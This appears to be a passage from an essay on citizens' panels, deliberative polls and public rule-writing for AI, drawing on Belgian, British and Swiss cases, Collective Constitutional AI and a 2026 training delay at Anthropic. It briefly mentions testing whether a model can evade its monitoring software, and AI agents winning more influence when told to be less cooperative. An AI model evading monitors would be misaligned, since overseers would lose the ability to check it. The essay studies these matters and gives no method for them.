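A deliberative poll, a method developed by the American political scientist James Fishkin, starts in much the same way, but members answer the same questionnaire at the beginning and end. It measures how informed discussion changed people's opinions and produces no joint recommendations. Meta ran one with Stanford University in 2023, in which 1,545 people in four countries discussed how chatbots should behave. South Korea's deliberation on two nuclear reactors combined both methods.

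The Belgian members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and people to take part throughout important decisions, such as medical diagnoses, instead of only approving the result. They wanted Europe to be able to force a company to withdraw a system that broke European rules, but they also wanted the EU to invest more in AI and make decisions faster.

Members' average agreement with "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Their trust in the Belgian government and the EU barely changed. The organisers had deliberately left out how AI and its components work, because they considered members' expertise "social and human, not technological". Trust in AI therefore rose without the lesson that many literacy courses put first. The cause could have been the demonstrations, the chance to question experts,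 or simply three pleasant weekends, and there was no comparison group to separate these. The members were also volunteers, almost all of whom agreed at the start that AI had many useful applications.

Britain's People's Panel on AI was smaller and quicker. Connected by Data, a campaign group, organised it in November 2023 with support from the Mozilla Foundation and others (Connected by Data, *People's Panel on AI*). Eleven members of the public attended the AI Fringe, a week of events held around the government's AI Safety Summit, and questioned the speakers. They asked for a global body on AI that included citizens, a public information campaign, help for workers whose jobs change, and a continuation of their own panel. Davies (2024), who worked for Connected by Data, noticed in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* that many of the Belgian panel's messages resembled those of the British panel.

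### Letting the public write a model's rules

Companies can also ask the public how a model should behave. Anthropic trains its models partly by Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written list of principles. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that had already worked with OpenAI to ask Americans which AI risks worried them most. The two invited members of the public to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

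*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults, a sample balanced by age, gender, income and region, voted on one another's proposed rules on an online platform called Polis. Participants could add their own rules after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

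To choose among these, the team used a score called group-aware consensus. Software grouped participants who voted alike, which produced two groups, one almost twice as large as the other. A rule's score is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other group that does. If 86% of each group agrees with a rule, it scores 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74, and passes the threshold of about 0.72. If 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller agree with a rule, its overall support is also 86%, but it scores 0.67 and fails.

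Anthropic trained one model on the public's rules and another on the company's own rules. The public's model showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability, and did equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it was more likely to reframe a question positively than to refuse to answer. The team had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its rules.

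*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that such a process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection because it prevents the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. But it protects only groups that the software detects. A religious minority making up 3% of the public would be scattered across both groups, so a rule that all its members opposed could still pass easily.

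### What became of the results

| Process | People | What they produced | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, UK, 2023 | 11 | Recommendations to government and industry | Members contributed to a research project |
| Anthropic's public rules, US, 2023 | 1,002 | Principles for a chatbot | A test model, and one principle for Claude |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 | Nine key messages | A reply from the prime minister |
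| Swiss citizens' assembly, 2025 | 40 | 20 proposals | A report in February 2026 |

Anthropic did not release its test model. When it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle drawn from the public's input, that Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. The change was small, but it was made to a product that people used.

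Belgium's prime minister thanked the panel in May 2024 and told its members that "now it is up to us to continue the work", according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. The panel was poorly timed, because negotiators had concluded their talks on the AI Act before it first met. Press Club Brussels noted that EU policy gave too little place to the members' worries about deepfakes and the environment. In Britain, UKAIRS reports, the members of the People's Panel worked with Public Voices in AI, a research project that also surveyed more than 3,500 people.

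EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents a Swiss project in which researchers at the technical university EPFL and the University of Geneva combined an assembly of 40 people with a survey of 734 residents of the French-speaking region. Elsewhere, much of what followed in 2025 and 2026 consisted of calls for more assemblies. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended one in its first interim report, which SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* summarises. The committee repeated the request in June 2026, and its vice-chair, a member of a governing party, was still urging the government to act, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A month later, campaigners and academics asked the UN to give citizens a formal track in its Global Dialogue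 on AI Governance, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026).

*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that countries building their own state-backed models should draft the principles with citizens, then test and revise them repeatedly. It argues that a democratic state can do this with a legitimacy that no company can claim. That is plausible for the state's own model, but companies own the frontier models that most people use.

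### Which questions need experts?

The public can help judge how much risk from advanced AI is acceptable, who should bear it, how fast development should go and who has the right to decide, because testing cannot answer these questions. Testers are still needed to find out how likely a model is to help someone break into a hospital's network, or whether it can evade the software that monitors it. A public panel or vote would add nothing to those results.

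British safety regulators have long treated a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most risk an industrial plant may impose on a member of the public. Engineers can estimate whether a plant meets that limit, but they cannot calculate what the limit should be. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent, and the public could help set one.

The division resembles the one Collins and Evans drew between technical and political work, and it becomes less clear when experts disagree. Suppose half the specialists think a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, and the other half think the chance is 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 200, almost entirely because of the higher estimate. Whether to act on the average, act on the worst estimate or wait for more tests depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Specialists can say how long more tests would take, but they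 have no special authority on how bad each mistake would be.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

A decision Anthropic made in late 2026 involves both kinds of question. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model reliably do what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new model in research on making AI more capable.

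| Part of the decision | What specialists can supply | What lay judgement could add |
|---|---|---|
| Will six weeks of work make the next model safer? | Most of the answer | Little |
| How far does the delay postpone dangerous abilities? | A forecast | Little |
| How good must the misuse filters be before release? | How often they fail, and with what results | What failure rate is tolerable |
| Is it right to keep a better model from its users meanwhile? | An estimate of the lost benefits | How to weigh those benefits against the risk |
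| Should one company slow down if its rivals may not? | An estimate of what rivals will do | Whether staying ahead justifies the danger |
| Should a company decide this alone? | What the law allows | Most of the answer |

Before weighing the drawbacks of the six-week training delay, a panel would need a forecast of how long it would postpone dangerous capabilities. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the median postponement would be two to three days, about 6% of the 42 days. A panel that heard only "six weeks" might expect a much longer postponement. It would also need to hear that the purpose of the delay was to do safety work, which the forecast doesn't measure.

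In Anthropic's own survey, more people chose safety over growth than chose slowing development, so a panel might have backed the security work and divided over the pause. But nobody knows, because the survey did not describe any particular decision. Wynne and Jasanoff would also ask who wrote the questions, because a company that asks people to choose between a six-week and a ten-week delay has already decided to train the model.

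### Objections to asking the public

Speed is the most obvious difficulty. The Belgian process took nearly 15 weeks from the first letters to the final vote. At that pace, a panel that began on the day of Amodei's announcement would report in mid-March, long after training was due to start. An assembly could not have advised on this delay, but it could have set conditions beforehand for others to apply, such as what a company must show before it trains a more powerful model. The report behind the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly for Britain, which would avoid starting from scratch each time. Conditions set in advance still go out of date, and Lundgren and Tallberg expect preferences to shift as people feel AI's effects.

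AI might speed up public input on AI policy. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this for Google DeepMind in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. An AI agent interviews a person and then argues on that person's behalf with other agents. The 746 participants tried three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities: joining a discussion with AI agents themselves, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI that decided alone. Most preferred to speak for themselves and liked the single AI least. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and speaking for themselves, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

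The same team ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people. An agent moved the budget closer to its client's wishes if the client had told it to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, as did those built on one company's model. People with higher AI literacy could therefore gain more say over policy because they know how to instruct an agent.

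Organisers can also steer a panel through the evidence they choose. The Belgian organisers picked the 15 demonstrations, though members chose the themes and an oversight committee observed. Anthropic's team wrote 21 example statements to start the voting. It also removed the proposed rule that an AI should report illegal activity, because a chatbot in 2023 could not report anything. That technical judgement has dated, since companies now run agents that can send messages and use other software, and removing the rule also removed a question about values. Huang and colleagues published their data so that critics could check such choices. Letting opposing sides choose the evidence, as South Korea did, is a stronger safeguard because critics can object before members have made up their minds.

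The Belgian case also shows how easily a sponsor can accept a report and do little with it. The usual remedy is a public promise, made beforehand, to respond to the recommendations. In Belgium's German-speaking community, a permanent citizens' council chooses topics for separate assemblies drawn by lot, and the parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and explain any that it rejects. AI companies could make the same commitment and still keep the final decision. A company that won't promise even a written answer probably wants the panel mainly for publicity.

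It is harder to decide how much authority a citizens' panel should have. Sixty people are too few for a reliable poll, and about 93% of the Belgians invited by letter did not volunteer. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that letting a small panel decide requires everyone else to defer blindly to people they did not elect. Members may have good reasons for their new views, but other citizens have not heard them. Lafont's argument is strong against panels that make binding decisions but weaker against panels that advise an elected body, especially if a larger survey then tests the panel's reasons. The Swiss combination of an assembly and a poll could be used this way.

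Some of the relevant facts are secret, because details of a model's weaknesses would help attackers and because companies guard their plans. Courts deal with a similar problem by showing confidential evidence to jurors who must not repeat it, and a small panel could work under the same rule. A panel on acceptable risk may not need the details, since it can decide what failure rate it would tolerate without knowing how to defeat a filter. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could read private information that organisations cannot share with the agents' clients. The clients would then have to trust an agent whose evidence they could not see, and perhaps the company that ran it, which is close to the problem public participation was meant to solve.

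### Does it raise trust among everyone else?

Members of a panel may come away more trusting, as the Belgians did, but 60 people are too few to change the result of a national poll. The effect on everyone else depends first on whether they hear about the panel. The Belgian members were surprised at how little interest the media took in their work, and the organisers' before-and-after figures cover only the members.

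The best evidence on how citizens' panels affect people who don't take part comes from politics in general. In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) gave about 3,100 Belgians different accounts of how the government had reached a decision. Compared with an ordinary decision by elected politicians, a citizens' panel raised political support when the government adopted its recommendations in full and lowered it when the government did not. The accounts were invented, so the effects of a real panel may be weaker or fade quickly. Still, a government or AI company that convenes a panel and then ignores it may end up with less trust than if it had never convened one.
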